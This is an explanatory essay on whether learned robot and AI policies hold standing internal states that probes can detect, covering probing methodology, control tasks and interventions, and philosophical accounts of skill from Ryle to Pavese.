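# Do learned robot and AI policies contain standing internal states that probes can find?

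## What a policy is, what a probe measures, and what "standing" can mean

A policy is the function that maps what an agent observes to its next action. The observation may be a camera image, a set of joint angles or the squares of a puzzle board, and the action may be a set of motor torques or a single move. In a learned policy, a neural network computes this function after being trained to do so. Such policies can do things that look like skills, such as walking over rough ground, planning routes and opening drawers. To find out what lies behind such an ability, researchers record the network's internal numbers while the policy runs and train a small second model, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether the robot's hand is holding a handle.

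Whether a successful probe has found a skill depends on what we mean by a skill. A person who can swim still has that ability while asleep. Philosophers call a state that someone has whether or not they are using it a standing state. A policy might contain a similarly lasting, reusable state for a probe to find, or it might contain only computation that happens afresh at each step. "Standing" can mean at least three things in a neural network, and probes give better evidence about some of them than about others.

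### Two ways to train a policy

In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function that assigns a number to what happens at each step, such as the distance a drawer has moved. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim as maximising the expected sum of rewards. For a run of T steps, that is E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], an average over the chance events in the environment and in the policy's own choices. Nobody shows the robot how to open the drawer or specifies what the network should represent, so an internal variable for "handle in grip" will exist only if training produced one.

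Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations. For example, a human operator opens drawers by remote control, and the recording supplies pairs of observations and actions. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning. The algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions are close, on average, to the recorded ones. The weakness of this method is covariate shift, which occurs when the policy drifts into situations that the demonstrations did not cover. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists covariate shift among the main obstacles to trustworthy use of cloned policies. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a slightly misaligned grasp is enough to start the drift. Low error on the demonstrations therefore does not guarantee that the robot finishes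 the job. A cloned policy may need little more inside it than what is needed to reproduce the operator's movements in situations close to the demonstrated ones, so a probing result from a robot that learned to walk by reward may not apply to it.

### What persists from one step to the next

A network's weights are the parameters set by training, and they stay fixed while the policy runs. Its activations, the values it computes while processing each input, change at every step.

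The simplest policy is feed-forward:

a = π(o)

Here o is the current observation and a is the action. The network computes its activations from o, produces a, and starts again from the next observation. Only its weights carry over from one step to the next. If two moments in a rollout (one run of the policy from start to finish) have exactly the same observation, they also have the same activations, whatever happened in between. Such a policy can still behave as though it remembered things, because the effects of earlier events can remain visible. For example, a half-open drawer stays half open, and the camera shows it.

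A recurrent policy also has a hidden state h, a vector of activations that the network carries forward. In the form that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, use, with h′ for the next hidden state,

h′ = f(h, o) and a = π(o, h).

In a recurrent policy, both the weights and h persist from step to step, though f rewrites h at every step. Suppose the robot pulls the top drawer and finds it locked. Locked and unlocked drawers look the same in the camera image, so a feed-forward policy may go back and pull again. A recurrent policy can carry the result of the failed pull in h and move on to the next drawer. Designers often clear h at the start of each episode, but Li and colleagues trained policies that kept it across episodes while the environment reset, so that the policy could adapt to a task over several attempts without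 changing its weights.

Some policies fall between these designs and receive a window of recent observations at every step. Only this buffer of inputs carries over from one step to the next, so the network recomputes anything it needs about the past each time.

The word "memory" can be ambiguous. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016) attributes two memories to an ordinary recurrent network: a short-term one in the hidden activity and a long-term one in the weights. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses the term only for the recurrent state. That narrower usage is better here because this report needs to distinguish weights from carried activations.

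### Stored, held and recurring states

A robot that can open drawers keeps its weights when someone switches it off, and those weights are why it can open drawers when it is switched on again. In this sense, a standing state is a *stored* state, meaning structure in the weights that exists whether or not the skill is in use. Every trained network has weights, so the claim that a policy has stored states is trivial if it means only that. A more interesting claim would be that some identifiable structure in the weights is used specifically for opening drawers, across different drawers and kitchens.

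A robot might find, partway through an episode, that the top drawer is locked. If the hidden state h carries that fact for the next forty steps, while the arm works on other drawers and the camera gives no hint of the lock, the policy has a *held* state. A held state lasts for part of an episode and disappears when the designer's code clears h. A purely feed-forward policy can't have one because it keeps no memory between steps.

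The remaining possibility is a *recurring* state. Each time the robot's hand closes on a drawer handle, in any kitchen, the same pattern of activations appears and triggers the pull. The pattern disappears when the hand lets go, and the network keeps no record of it between drawers. It is standing only in the sense that the network produces the same pattern, with the same role, whenever the situation recurs. A feed-forward policy can have many recurring states.

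A robot could have any of these without the others. Its weights might produce competent pulling by using a different activation pattern for each type of handle. The skill would then have a stored basis but no single recurring state. The robot might also hold the fact about the locked drawer without having a common pattern for pulling.

A probe reads activations, either h or those of another layer, which depend on both the weights and the current input, so it never reads a stored state directly. When the policy is off, there are no activations to probe. From a probe's results we can infer something about the weights, but the inference has a known gap. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) cites several studies that trained probes on randomised versions of a network and found that the probes could recover a good deal even from random features. A high score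 on the trained policy may therefore owe little to what training stored in it, and a comparison with an untrained copy is needed to connect the score to learning.

### How a linear probe works

Most probes are linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, give the standard form:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, W and b are the probe's parameters, and ŷ is its prediction. For a category such as "handle in grip, yes or no", g is a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. For a continuous quantity such as the distance a drawer has moved, g leaves the value unchanged. Training the probe changes only W and b and leaves the policy's weights frozen.

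To build a probe, a researcher runs the policy many times and records the activations and the label's true value at each step. A simulator or a sensor supplies the true value. A fitting procedure then adjusts W and b to reduce the prediction error. Some labels become known only after the step they describe. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) probed an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. One label was the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, which was known only once the episode was over.

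A probe should be tested on whole rollouts held out of its training data. Neighbouring steps in a rollout are nearly identical, so a probe trained on step 50 can easily do well on step 51. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, therefore split the data 70/30 by episode. Bush and colleagues trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 more from a separate set of levels. They also trained a second set of probes on the raw observation. If such a probe does as well as the one trained on the activations, the policy's internal processing has added nothing to what could be read directly from the board.

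The choice of rollouts also affects the result. A competent policy may spend nearly all its time in a few situations, and a probe that works in those may fail elsewhere. Allchin therefore repeated the probing on random play, to separate what the network encodes from the effect of which situations the agent's own behaviour led to.

### Two corrections to a raw score

Suppose that a probe for "handle in grip" is right on 92 percent of held-out steps. (The numbers for the drawer robot are invented.) In 80 percent of those steps the hand holds no handle, so a rule that always answers "no" scores 0.80 without looking at anything. Allchin uses a measure called recovery, the share of the available room above that rule which the probe attains:

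recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority) = (0.92 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.60

A rescaled accuracy of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the most common label, and 1 means a perfect read-out. The same raw accuracy of 0.92 rescales to 0.84 if the label is evenly split, but to only 0.20 if the majority share is 0.90. Accuracies from two robots, or from two labels on one robot, are hard to compare without this rescaling. Bush and colleagues faced severe imbalance because the agent never revisits most squares of a Sokoban board, and they reported F1 scores averaged over the classes instead of accuracy.

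The other correction concerns the probe's own capacity to learn. A flexible enough probe can memorise its way to a good score with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on word representations from the language model ELMo. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same tag wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference:

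selectivity = accuracy on the real label − accuracy on the control label

A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer had almost the same accuracy on the real task, at 97.2 and 97.3 percent. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2 percent and the other scored 92.8 percent. Selectivity, the difference between real and control accuracy, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

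For the drawer robot, one could assign each drawer in the data set a fixed random "yes" or "no", with the same 80/20 balance as the real label, and use the same drawers in the test rollouts. Suppose the linear probe scores 0.83 on this control. Its selectivity is then 0.92 − 0.83 = 0.09. A larger, nonlinear probe scores 0.93 on the real label and 0.91 on the control, so its selectivity is only 0.02, although its recovery is slightly better at 0.65. The larger probe can evidently distinguish the drawers and memorize the label assigned to each.

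The control task has to contain a regularity that a probe could memorise, because with fresh random labels at every step any probe would score at chance on new data and the control would test nothing. In language, word types supply this regularity, but Belinkov remarks that it is less clear how to extend the idea beyond properties of single words. For sequences, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives each position in the chain a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering a state's position in the chain. For a robot, the labels could be assigned by time step. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the control may be a trivial task quite unlike the real one. That seems a good reason not to treat any particular selectivity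 value as a pass mark, though it does not remove the contrast between 26.0 and 4.5.

### Decodable does not mean used

A probe that still succeeds after both corrections shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the policy acts on it. The colour of the drawer will very likely be decodable from the early layers of any policy that receives camera images, because the image contains it, yet the robot may pull red and white drawers in exactly the same way. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' representations.

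Even when the network does use the information, the probe may have picked out the wrong direction in the activations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in probes for continuous quantities. Such a probe minimises squared error, often with an added penalty λ‖W‖² on large weights. Along any one principal direction of the activations, the weight it settles on is

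w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of that direction with the target, σ² is the variance of the activations along it and n is the number of samples. With no penalty, a direction that barely varies can receive an enormous weight. Take one direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 1, and another with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. The weights come out at 0.5 and 10. Set λ/n to 0.01 and they become roughly 0.5 and 0.1.

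Emneby and colleagues tested the consequence on a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a process with known hidden states. The unpenalised probe decoded the hidden state with an error about forty times smaller than the penalised probe's. But when they edited the activations along each probe's directions, the unpenalised probe's edits produced outputs with an error about a hundred times larger than the penalised probe's edits did. They chose the penalty by its performance on such edits, which partly explains the size of this gap but not the unpenalised probe's failure.

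Edits of this kind are interventions: deliberate changes to activations or weights, made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. One type removes information. If w is the direction that a probe found, then

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

is the same activation with its component along w deleted. Another type copies that component from a different run, and a third adds a multiple of w to push the network towards one value of the label. Each yields a definite prediction for the drawer robot. Delete "handle in grip" and the arm should fail to start pulling although the hand is on the handle. Add it while the hand is empty and the arm should pull at the air. The prediction needs to be that specific, because a large enough disturbance will disrupt any policy. Allchin compares each edit with a random direction of equal size, which separates the effect of this direction from the effect of being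 pushed at all.

Interventions can also give some evidence of a stored state, since one can alter a policy's weights and test whether it gets worse at opening drawers but keeps its other abilities. If a deletion changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same action by another path, as Barez and colleagues point out. The tool may also have failed. In one experiment from *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), pushing a language model's activations at the point where the answer comes out changed none of 400 answers. The push was meant to check that the method worked, and under a rule set in advance, this outcome was to be called "uninterpretable". Even when an edit produces the expected behaviour, it may have shifted several features at once and worked by a route that the network does not normally take.

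### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

The best-known case comes from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) probed a network trained only to produce legal moves. Linear probes did poorly at recovering the board position, while nonlinear probes were highly accurate, which suggested that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. But the linear probes did poorly largely because they were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, and found that the network represents the board linearly. Simple vector arithmetic on that representation also controlled the network's moves.

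The old labels failed because the network produces moves for both sides in turn, so a disc that is "mine" is black on one move and white on the next. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe must combine the disc's status with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. With the old labels, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports linear probe accuracies of about 75 percent at every layer, which someone could easily have taken as evidence that the network represents the board only partially.

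The same could happen with a robot. A probe for a handle's position in room coordinates may fail on a policy that precisely represents the handle's distance from the gripper. Belinkov lists this as a limit of probing in general, because the researcher has to choose the property in advance and will tend to choose one that seems relevant to a person. A probe can also fail because it is applied to the wrong layer or has too few rollouts.

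A nonlinear probe can find some codes that a linear one misses, but it may also learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, which is the problem selectivity was meant to expose. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and others that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to almost any account of its workings. The Othello case suggests trying other labels when only a nonlinear probe succeeds, before concluding that the code is complicated.

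## Skills as dispositions and skills as standing states

A good fencer is still a good fencer while she is asleep. Philosophers disagree about what her skill consists in during that time. Some think it is a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile, for example, because it would break if it fell. Others think her skill is a standing state, such as knowing certain facts about fencing, that explains why she fences well when she is awake. One can hold both views, because a disposition may depend on an underlying state. But the accounts differ on what someone examining her brain as she slept would have to find to conclude that she can fence.

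### Ryle's regress argument

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, and most of the modern debate responds to him. According to the legend, acting intelligently means first considering a rule or a fact about what to do, and then acting on it. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself and then cooks, and a fencer tells herself that a low attack calls for a low parry (a blocking movement of the sword) and then parries.

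Ryle pointed out that people do many things intelligently without being able to state any rules for them. Someone who makes good jokes usually can't give a recipe for one. People also reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules for doing so, and he could extract those rules only because people were already following them.

His main objection, however, is that the legend leads to an infinite regress. A person can consider a rule well or badly. The fencer might think of a rule that has nothing to do with the attack coming at her. She might also recall the right rule and apply it badly, since a general rule cannot cover every detail of this opponent's reach and speed. If an act is intelligent only when an intelligent act of considering comes before it, then she must first consider which rule to consider, and before that how to do so, and so on without end, so she would never parry.

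The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument from three premises:

1. Anyone who performs an action employs her knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some proposition p.
3. To employ the knowledge that p, one must contemplate p.

Suppose that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a proposition, and that using this knowledge requires contemplating the proposition. A fencer who parries uses her knowledge of how to parry, so she must contemplate some proposition p. But contemplating p is also an action, so she must know how to do that too, which requires knowing and contemplating a further proposition q, and so on without end. Since people do manage to act, at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the premise that knowing how consists in knowing propositions.

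Philosophers who want to keep that idea usually reject the premise about contemplation. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that a person shows she knows that turning the knob will open the door just by turning it, without putting that proposition to herself. The claim that every action uses knowledge of how to do it also looks too strong. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If the claim holds only for intentional actions, and contemplating a proposition need not be intentional, the regress stops.

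These replies work against the version of the argument that requires contemplation, but Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 without that requirement. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot does something intelligent, though she did not intend to remember. If every intelligent performance, intentional or not, draws on know-how, then applying the right piece of knowledge at the right moment may itself require know-how.

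Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, argues that the regress comes from the word "use". If skilled behaviour uses know-how, and using know-how is something a person can do well or badly, there is a regress even if know-how has nothing to do with propositions. So the regress cannot count specifically against explaining skill by knowledge of facts. Pavese's solution is that a skilled action manifests knowledge, as breaking manifests a glass's fragility. The glass doesn't do anything, skilfully or otherwise, to use its fragility. This answer seems right, and it leaves Ryle with the narrower but still important conclusion that an account of skill cannot explain a skilled performance by an inner performance that itself takes skill.

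Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, thinks that this is closer to what Ryle wanted to show. On Small's reading, Ryle was attacking the idea that a bodily movement is neither intelligent nor stupid in itself and gets its intelligence from a mental cause, whether or not that cause involves propositions. If Small is right, someone who found the cause of the fencer's parry in her brain would not have found what makes the parry skilful. Ryle's example is a clown whose audience admires the tumbling they can see, not a second performance inside his head. Ryle says that a camera can't record the skill separately from the tumbling, because a skill is not a happening.

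### What Ryle means by a disposition

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle holds that a skill is a disposition or a complex of dispositions. The simplest dispositions have one kind of manifestation, as when brittle things shatter or a habitual smoker smokes. Others, which philosophers call multi-track, have indefinitely many kinds. A hard object resists being deformed, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts a person who bumps into it. In Ryle's example, Jane Austen could not convey the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* through one typical reaction, so she had to show what the heroine did, said and felt in many situations.

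Skills are multi-track too, so a single success is weak evidence of skill. When a soldier hits the bull's eye, onlookers can judge whether he was lucky by watching whether he hits it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and by listening to the advice he gives his neighbour. Similar evidence for the fencer would include how she handles unfamiliar opponents, whether she recovers after a slip, and whether she can spot a beginner's mistakes.

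Ryle also distinguished skills from habits. Drill produces habits. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until he can do it without thinking, and each performance copies the one before. Training, which produces skills, may include drill, but it also develops the learner's judgement, so each performance can improve on earlier ones. Ryle contrasts a person strolling along a pavement with a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind in the dark. The mountaineer tests his footholds, watches for emergencies and repeats whatever works.

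Commentators disagree about Ryle's contrast between skill and habit. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, take it to be essential to his view and read it as a difference in category, so that a skill is not merely a more complicated habit. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, accepts Ryle's attack on intellectualism but argues that the contrast depends on confusing different senses and disappears once we separate them. Fencing illustrates why the line is hard to draw. A fencer who has drilled her basic parry thousands of times no longer attends to it, yet she times it differently for each opponent. It would be odd to exclude the parry from her skill because she acquired it largely through drill.

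Ryle's most important claim for the sleeping fencer is about dispositions in general. He held that a thing with a dispositional property is liable to enter a particular state, or to change in a particular way, when some condition is met. Having the property is "not to be in a particular state", he wrote, nor is it to be changing. His example is a sleeping man who knows French. Saying that he knows French does not describe his present condition, but gives us what Ryle calls an inference ticket, which entitles us to infer that he will probably understand a French telegram if someone hands him one after he wakes.

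Ryle expected the objection that a statement such as "he speaks French" could not be true unless some hidden process were going on in the man. He replied that we often know that somebody speaks French without having discovered any such process, and that its only use would be to justify predictions we already make successfully. The essay *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* compares this with banking, where a person can know everything worth knowing about bank balances while having no idea how banks maintain them.

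On Ryle's account, the sleeping fencer has her skill because an open-ended set of conditional statements is true of her. If someone woke her, gave her a sword and attacked, she would parry. If he feinted, she would probably not fall for it. We judge whether these statements are true from her record in competition and training, so an examination of her brain would not have to find anything in particular. Ryle can accept that a brain injury could end her fencing, but he denies that "she can fence" is a report about what is in her brain.

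### Armstrong's reply

David Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), argued that something actual must make such conditional statements true. If two panes of glass had never been struck and were alike in every actual respect, including their structure, nothing would explain why one would shatter under a light blow and the other would not. So a disposition requires a categorical basis, an underlying structure that the object has now and that is responsible for what it would do. The basis of the glass's fragility is the bonds between its atoms.

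Armstrong also held that the disposition is identical with this basis. On his view, "brittleness" refers to a state of the glass by its effects, much as "the cause of the fever" may refer to a virus before anyone has identified it. Later research identifies the state in terms other than its effects.

Ryle's remarks about hidden processes do not answer this argument. Armstrong needs only a structure in the sleeping fencer, like the bonds in an undisturbed pane of glass, and such a structure can be there without any process going on. Ryle also denied that dispositional statements report unobserved states of affairs, on the grounds that we can tell who knows French without looking inside anyone. But this shows only that we can know about a disposition without knowing its basis, just as people knew that glass was brittle long before they knew about chemical bonds.

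On Armstrong's view, then, the brain examination could find the fencer's skill, because the skill is an arrangement of her nervous system that persists while she sleeps. A picture of the arrangement would not be enough to identify it, since a pattern of connections does not show which skill it underlies. The examiner would also have to show that the arrangement produces her parries and attacks when she is awake.

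Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson raised a problem for the claim that a disposition is identical with its causal basis in *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982). One object may be fragile because of its molecular bonds and another because of its crystalline structure. If fragility were identical with both, the two would be identical with each other, which they are not. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson accepted that every disposition has a causal basis but concluded that the disposition is distinct from it. On this account, to be fragile is to have some property or other that would cause the object to break when struck.

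A defender of Armstrong can fall back on the claim that *this* glass's fragility is identical with *this* glass's structure. That may be enough for examining one fencer at one time, but another fencer might be just as good with a differently organised brain, and the same fencer might lose her skill after a stroke and regain it through different tissue. In either case, an examiner who failed to find the familiar structure could not conclude that the skill was missing.

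It is also unclear whether a multi-track skill has one basis or several. The fencer parries, feints, judges distance and notices when an opponent is tired, and separate structures might support these abilities. Gareth Evans's test for tacit knowledge is relevant here because it looks for a common cause behind a group of abilities. Armstrong's argument shows only that what the fencer would do must have some basis, which could be a collection of unrelated mechanisms.

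### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001) by looking at how we ascribe knowledge. "She knows where to buy a newspaper" means roughly that she knows, of some place, that it is a place to buy a newspaper. "She knows when to leave" and "she knows whom to ask" likewise mean that she knows an answer to a question. "She knows how to parry" has the same grammatical form, so it should mean that she knows, of some way of parrying, that it is a way for her to parry. They conclude that knowing how is knowing that something is the case.

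This seems to make know-how too easy to acquire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that this is a way he could swim. The beginner believes the instructor and so knows a true answer to the question of how he could swim, but he might still drown if he fell into the pool.

Stanley and Williamson answered that someone who knows how to swim thinks of the way of swimming under a practical mode of presentation. Two people can know the same fact about a street but think of the street differently, as when one knows it from a map and the other from walking along it. Similarly, the beginner thinks of the stroke as "what that person is doing", while the swimmer thinks of it in a way tied to doing it. Critics complained that this idea is obscure, or that it reintroduces know-how under another name.

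In 2011, Stanley tried to explain know-how without practical modes of presentation. He suggested that a beginner learns only that this is how he could swim after training. To know how to swim now, he would have to know that this is how he can swim in his present physical condition. Ephraim Glick's reply describes Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims. Her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present condition. She has the knowledge Stanley required, but she would still drown. The example suggests that intellectualists need some account of practical representation.

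The linguistic argument has limits. Pavese notes that the parallel between knowing how and knowing that is much looser in some languages other than English. Habgood-Coote, in *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions*, reports Glick's further point that the grammar shows only what know-how is *about*. Know-how may be a relation to propositions without being ordinary theoretical knowledge. It might, for instance, be an ability involving propositions.

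On the 2001 intellectualist view, the sleeping fencer has know-how because she knows, of certain ways of parrying and attacking, that they are ways for her to parry and attack. She knows this while asleep, just as she knows her own address. Ryle could accept that she knows these facts and still deny that her knowledge is a standing state, because he thought "know" and "believe" were themselves words for dispositions. His example is a skater who insists that the ice will bear his weight but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. His behavior counts against his believing it, however often he repeats the sentence. In *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, Longworth (2025) asks whether factual knowledge is a capacity or something categorical, and the linguistic argument leaves that open.

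If know-how does require a representation of w in the brain, a stored description of the parry would not be enough, since someone who has read a fencing manual could have that too. The examiner would have to find a representation that can guide the movement. Even then, he could not conclude that she can fence, because on the 2001 view a person can know how to do something without being able to do it.

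### Standing answers and answers on the fly

If know-how is knowledge of answers to questions, the fencer might have the answers in advance or produce them when she needs them. Habgood-Coote illustrates the difference with two sentences. The first, "Bilal knows how to spell 'DOG'", ascribes standing knowledge to Bilal, because he already has the answer and it is the same every time. The second is "Elsa knows how to calm people down". People need calming down for different reasons, and Elsa probably doesn't have one answer that fits them all. The simplest explanation of why the sentence is true is that she can work out what to do with each person.

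Habgood-Coote proposes that know-how in general is an ability of Elsa's kind. To know how to do something is to be able to answer, "on the fly", the question of how to do it. The person must be able to produce answers in practical situations, as she acts and not beforehand, and they must be detailed enough to fit the particular situation. She may be unable to put them into words. A climber who has learned a difficult wall might be unable to say how to climb it unless the holds are in front of her.

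A fencer seems to have both kinds of knowledge. The question of how to grip the sword has a fairly stable answer, and it is natural to say that she knows it all night. The question of how to deal with a tall left-hander who has just changed the rhythm of his attacks has no answer until there is such an opponent. If her know-how consisted entirely of standing answers, the examiner would have to find a very large stock of them, including answers for situations she has never met. On Habgood-Coote's account, he would have to find only whatever enables her to arrive at answers, and he could not read off the answers, which do not yet exist.

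### Skill as a disposition to know

Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, also allow for knowledge that a person acquires only in the situation. They distinguish skill from knowing how, and say that to be skilled at an activity is to be disposed to form knowledge appropriate for guiding particular instances of it. In one of their examples, a fencer's skill disposes her to know whether and when to attack.

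In Stanley and Williamson's account, a skill is a disposition that manifests, in the strict sense, in states of knowledge, such as a fencer's knowledge that this opponent is about to lunge. That knowledge guides an action, which manifests the skill in a looser sense. Similarly, they say, a "Handle with care" label on a crate manifests a vase's fragility although the vase has not broken.

They chose the word "disposition" over "competence" to avoid a regress like the one Ryle described. If a fencer's skill were a skill in acquiring knowledge about fencing, she would need a further skill in acquiring the knowledge that guides the first skill, and so on. A disposition to acquire knowledge need not be a skill, just as fragility is a disposition but not a skill.

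Stanley and Williamson cite research on cricket as evidence that skills manifest in knowledge. A ball may reach the batsman at up to 160 kilometres an hour, so he has to choose his shot early. Advanced players, unlike novices, pick up information from the movement of the bowler's arm before he releases the ball. Stanley and Williamson describe this anticipation as coming to know where the ball will go.

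Because the knowledge is specific to the situation, the account easily explains how skilled people handle new situations. With the same skill, a conversationalist knows to speak at one moment and to stop at another. The account also explains why strength is not a skill. Two people who lift with the same technique are equally skilled even if one manages 100 pounds and the other 150, because they know the same things about how to grip the bar and when to use their full force. Skill can also come in degrees, which Ryle had thought was a problem for intellectualism, because a person can become disposed to know relevant facts faster, or to know more or better ones.

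Stanley and Williamson say that a skill is a standing state. They argue that there must be such a state as skill at scoring against good defenders in basketball, since otherwise nothing would explain why some people receive such high salaries for playing. The salaries suggest that players differ in some lasting way, but a disposition of the kind Ryle described would explain that just as well. Stanley and Williamson also say that the standing state is simply a disposition to know the relevant facts, so they don't use the term to mean a categorical basis or a stored piece of knowledge.

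They also don't take a side between Ryle and Armstrong on what dispositions are, or assume any other analysis of dispositions, partly because of cases such as a fragile glass in hard packing material. The glass is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck it. The same problem arises for the sleeping fencer. If someone attacked her in bed, she would not parry, at least not before waking up, but she still has her skill.

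On the 2017 account, the sleeping fencer has the disposition all night, but she lacks the knowledge that would manifest it, which is knowledge of whether to attack *now*. She may also remember helpful facts, such as a rival's favourite opening. Stanley and Williamson allow for such retained knowledge, as with a chess player's knowledge of openings, but they do not require it. An examiner who found no stored rules of fencing would therefore have no reason to deny that she is skilled. A better test would be to wake her and see whether she can tell from an opponent's first movements what the opponent will do next.

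If he still wanted to find a basis for the disposition, he would have to decide whether a change of basis makes it a different disposition. Stanley and Williamson mention in a note that if dispositions with different bases count as different dispositions, a new disposition to know may be only a new basis for knowing the same things. A fencer who relearned her sport after a brain injury could then have a new disposition, although she fenced the same way as before.

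### Motor skill and control

The 2017 account covers knowing when to lunge in much more detail than lunging itself. Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer had already discussed how people carry out movements in *Motor Skill Depends on Knowledge of Facts* (2013). They divided motor skill into knowledge of what to do, which allows a person to select the right action, and motor acuity, which is the precision with which she carries it out. They compared motor acuity to sharpness of vision and accepted that it may not require knowledge of any facts. Both components improve with practice.

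Their main example was the patient known as H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery. He learned to trace a shape while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over several days without remembering that he had practised. Many psychologists took this to show that motor skill is independent of factual knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer replied that the experimenters had to tell H.M. what to do at every session. He kept his improved precision from one day to the next, but he knew what the task was only from the instructions. Without that knowledge, they argued, he did not have the whole skill.

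The reply is convincing up to a point, since H.M.'s case does not show that a person can have a skill while knowing nothing about the activity. But it does show that part of what he acquired lasted from day to day without any memory of having acquired it, and that part is important in fencing. Two fencers may both know that this is the moment to lunge, but only one of them may be able to put the point of her sword where she wants it.

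Ellen Fridland pressed this objection in *They've Lost Control* (2014). She argued that a theory of skill has to explain control, meaning the exact ways a skilled performer adjusts and guides her actions. In her view, Stanley reduces control to an automatic mechanism that knowledge merely sets off. Such a mechanism might produce precise movements, but it would not easily explain why they respond so intelligently to the performer's aims. A fencer who sees her target draw back during a lunge will lengthen the lunge, redirect the point or abandon the attack, depending on what she is trying to achieve, and she does this much faster than she could think it through.

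Stanley and Krakauer would therefore ask the examiner to find both the sleeping fencer's knowledge of what to do in a bout and whatever makes her movements precise. If Fridland's objection is right, the examiner could find both and still miss the skill. The examiner would also have to find the connection between them that lets the fencer's aims alter the details of a movement while she is making it.

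### Pavese on learning, control and practical representation

Control is also one of two features that Pavese uses to distinguish skills from other abilities. Most writers agree that controlling an action means at least being able to refrain from it, stop it, and adjust it as it develops. Digestion and reflexes do not meet this condition. Control also separates skills from virtues. A chess player who makes a bad move on purpose may still be an excellent player, but if a person chooses not to help when kindness requires it, we have reason to doubt that she is kind.

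The other feature is that people have to learn skills, in a demanding sense of "learn". A baby's instinct to cry develops in almost any normal environment, while sailing develops among people who live near water and have others to learn from. Learning a skill such as fencing is also optional, whereas every healthy person develops general faculties such as perception and memory to some degree, though these may improve with practice.

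Pavese uses both features against the 2017 account. Perception is arguably a disposition to acquire knowledge, so the account does not explain why fencing is a skill and eyesight is not. And if skills strictly manifest in knowledge, they manifest in something people do not control as they control their actions. Stanley and Williamson can reply that skills also manifest, in a looser sense, in the actions that the knowledge guides. Pavese answers that this looser sense seems ad hoc. If it were generalized, a disposition would manifest in anything that its strict manifestation explains, including a spectator's envy of an athlete's performance.

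Pavese herself returns to the view that skill is a standing state. A fencer controls her attack because she knows, as she makes it, which means she is taking to which end. This knowledge is occurrent, meaning that it is active at that moment, but she could hardly have it unless she already knew how to attack, and that know-how is standing knowledge. People also learn skills from one another through imitation, practice and spoken correction. Pavese argues that if a learner can revise her skill in the light of evidence and instruction, the standing state must be one of propositional knowledge, since that is the sort of thing evidence and instruction can revise.

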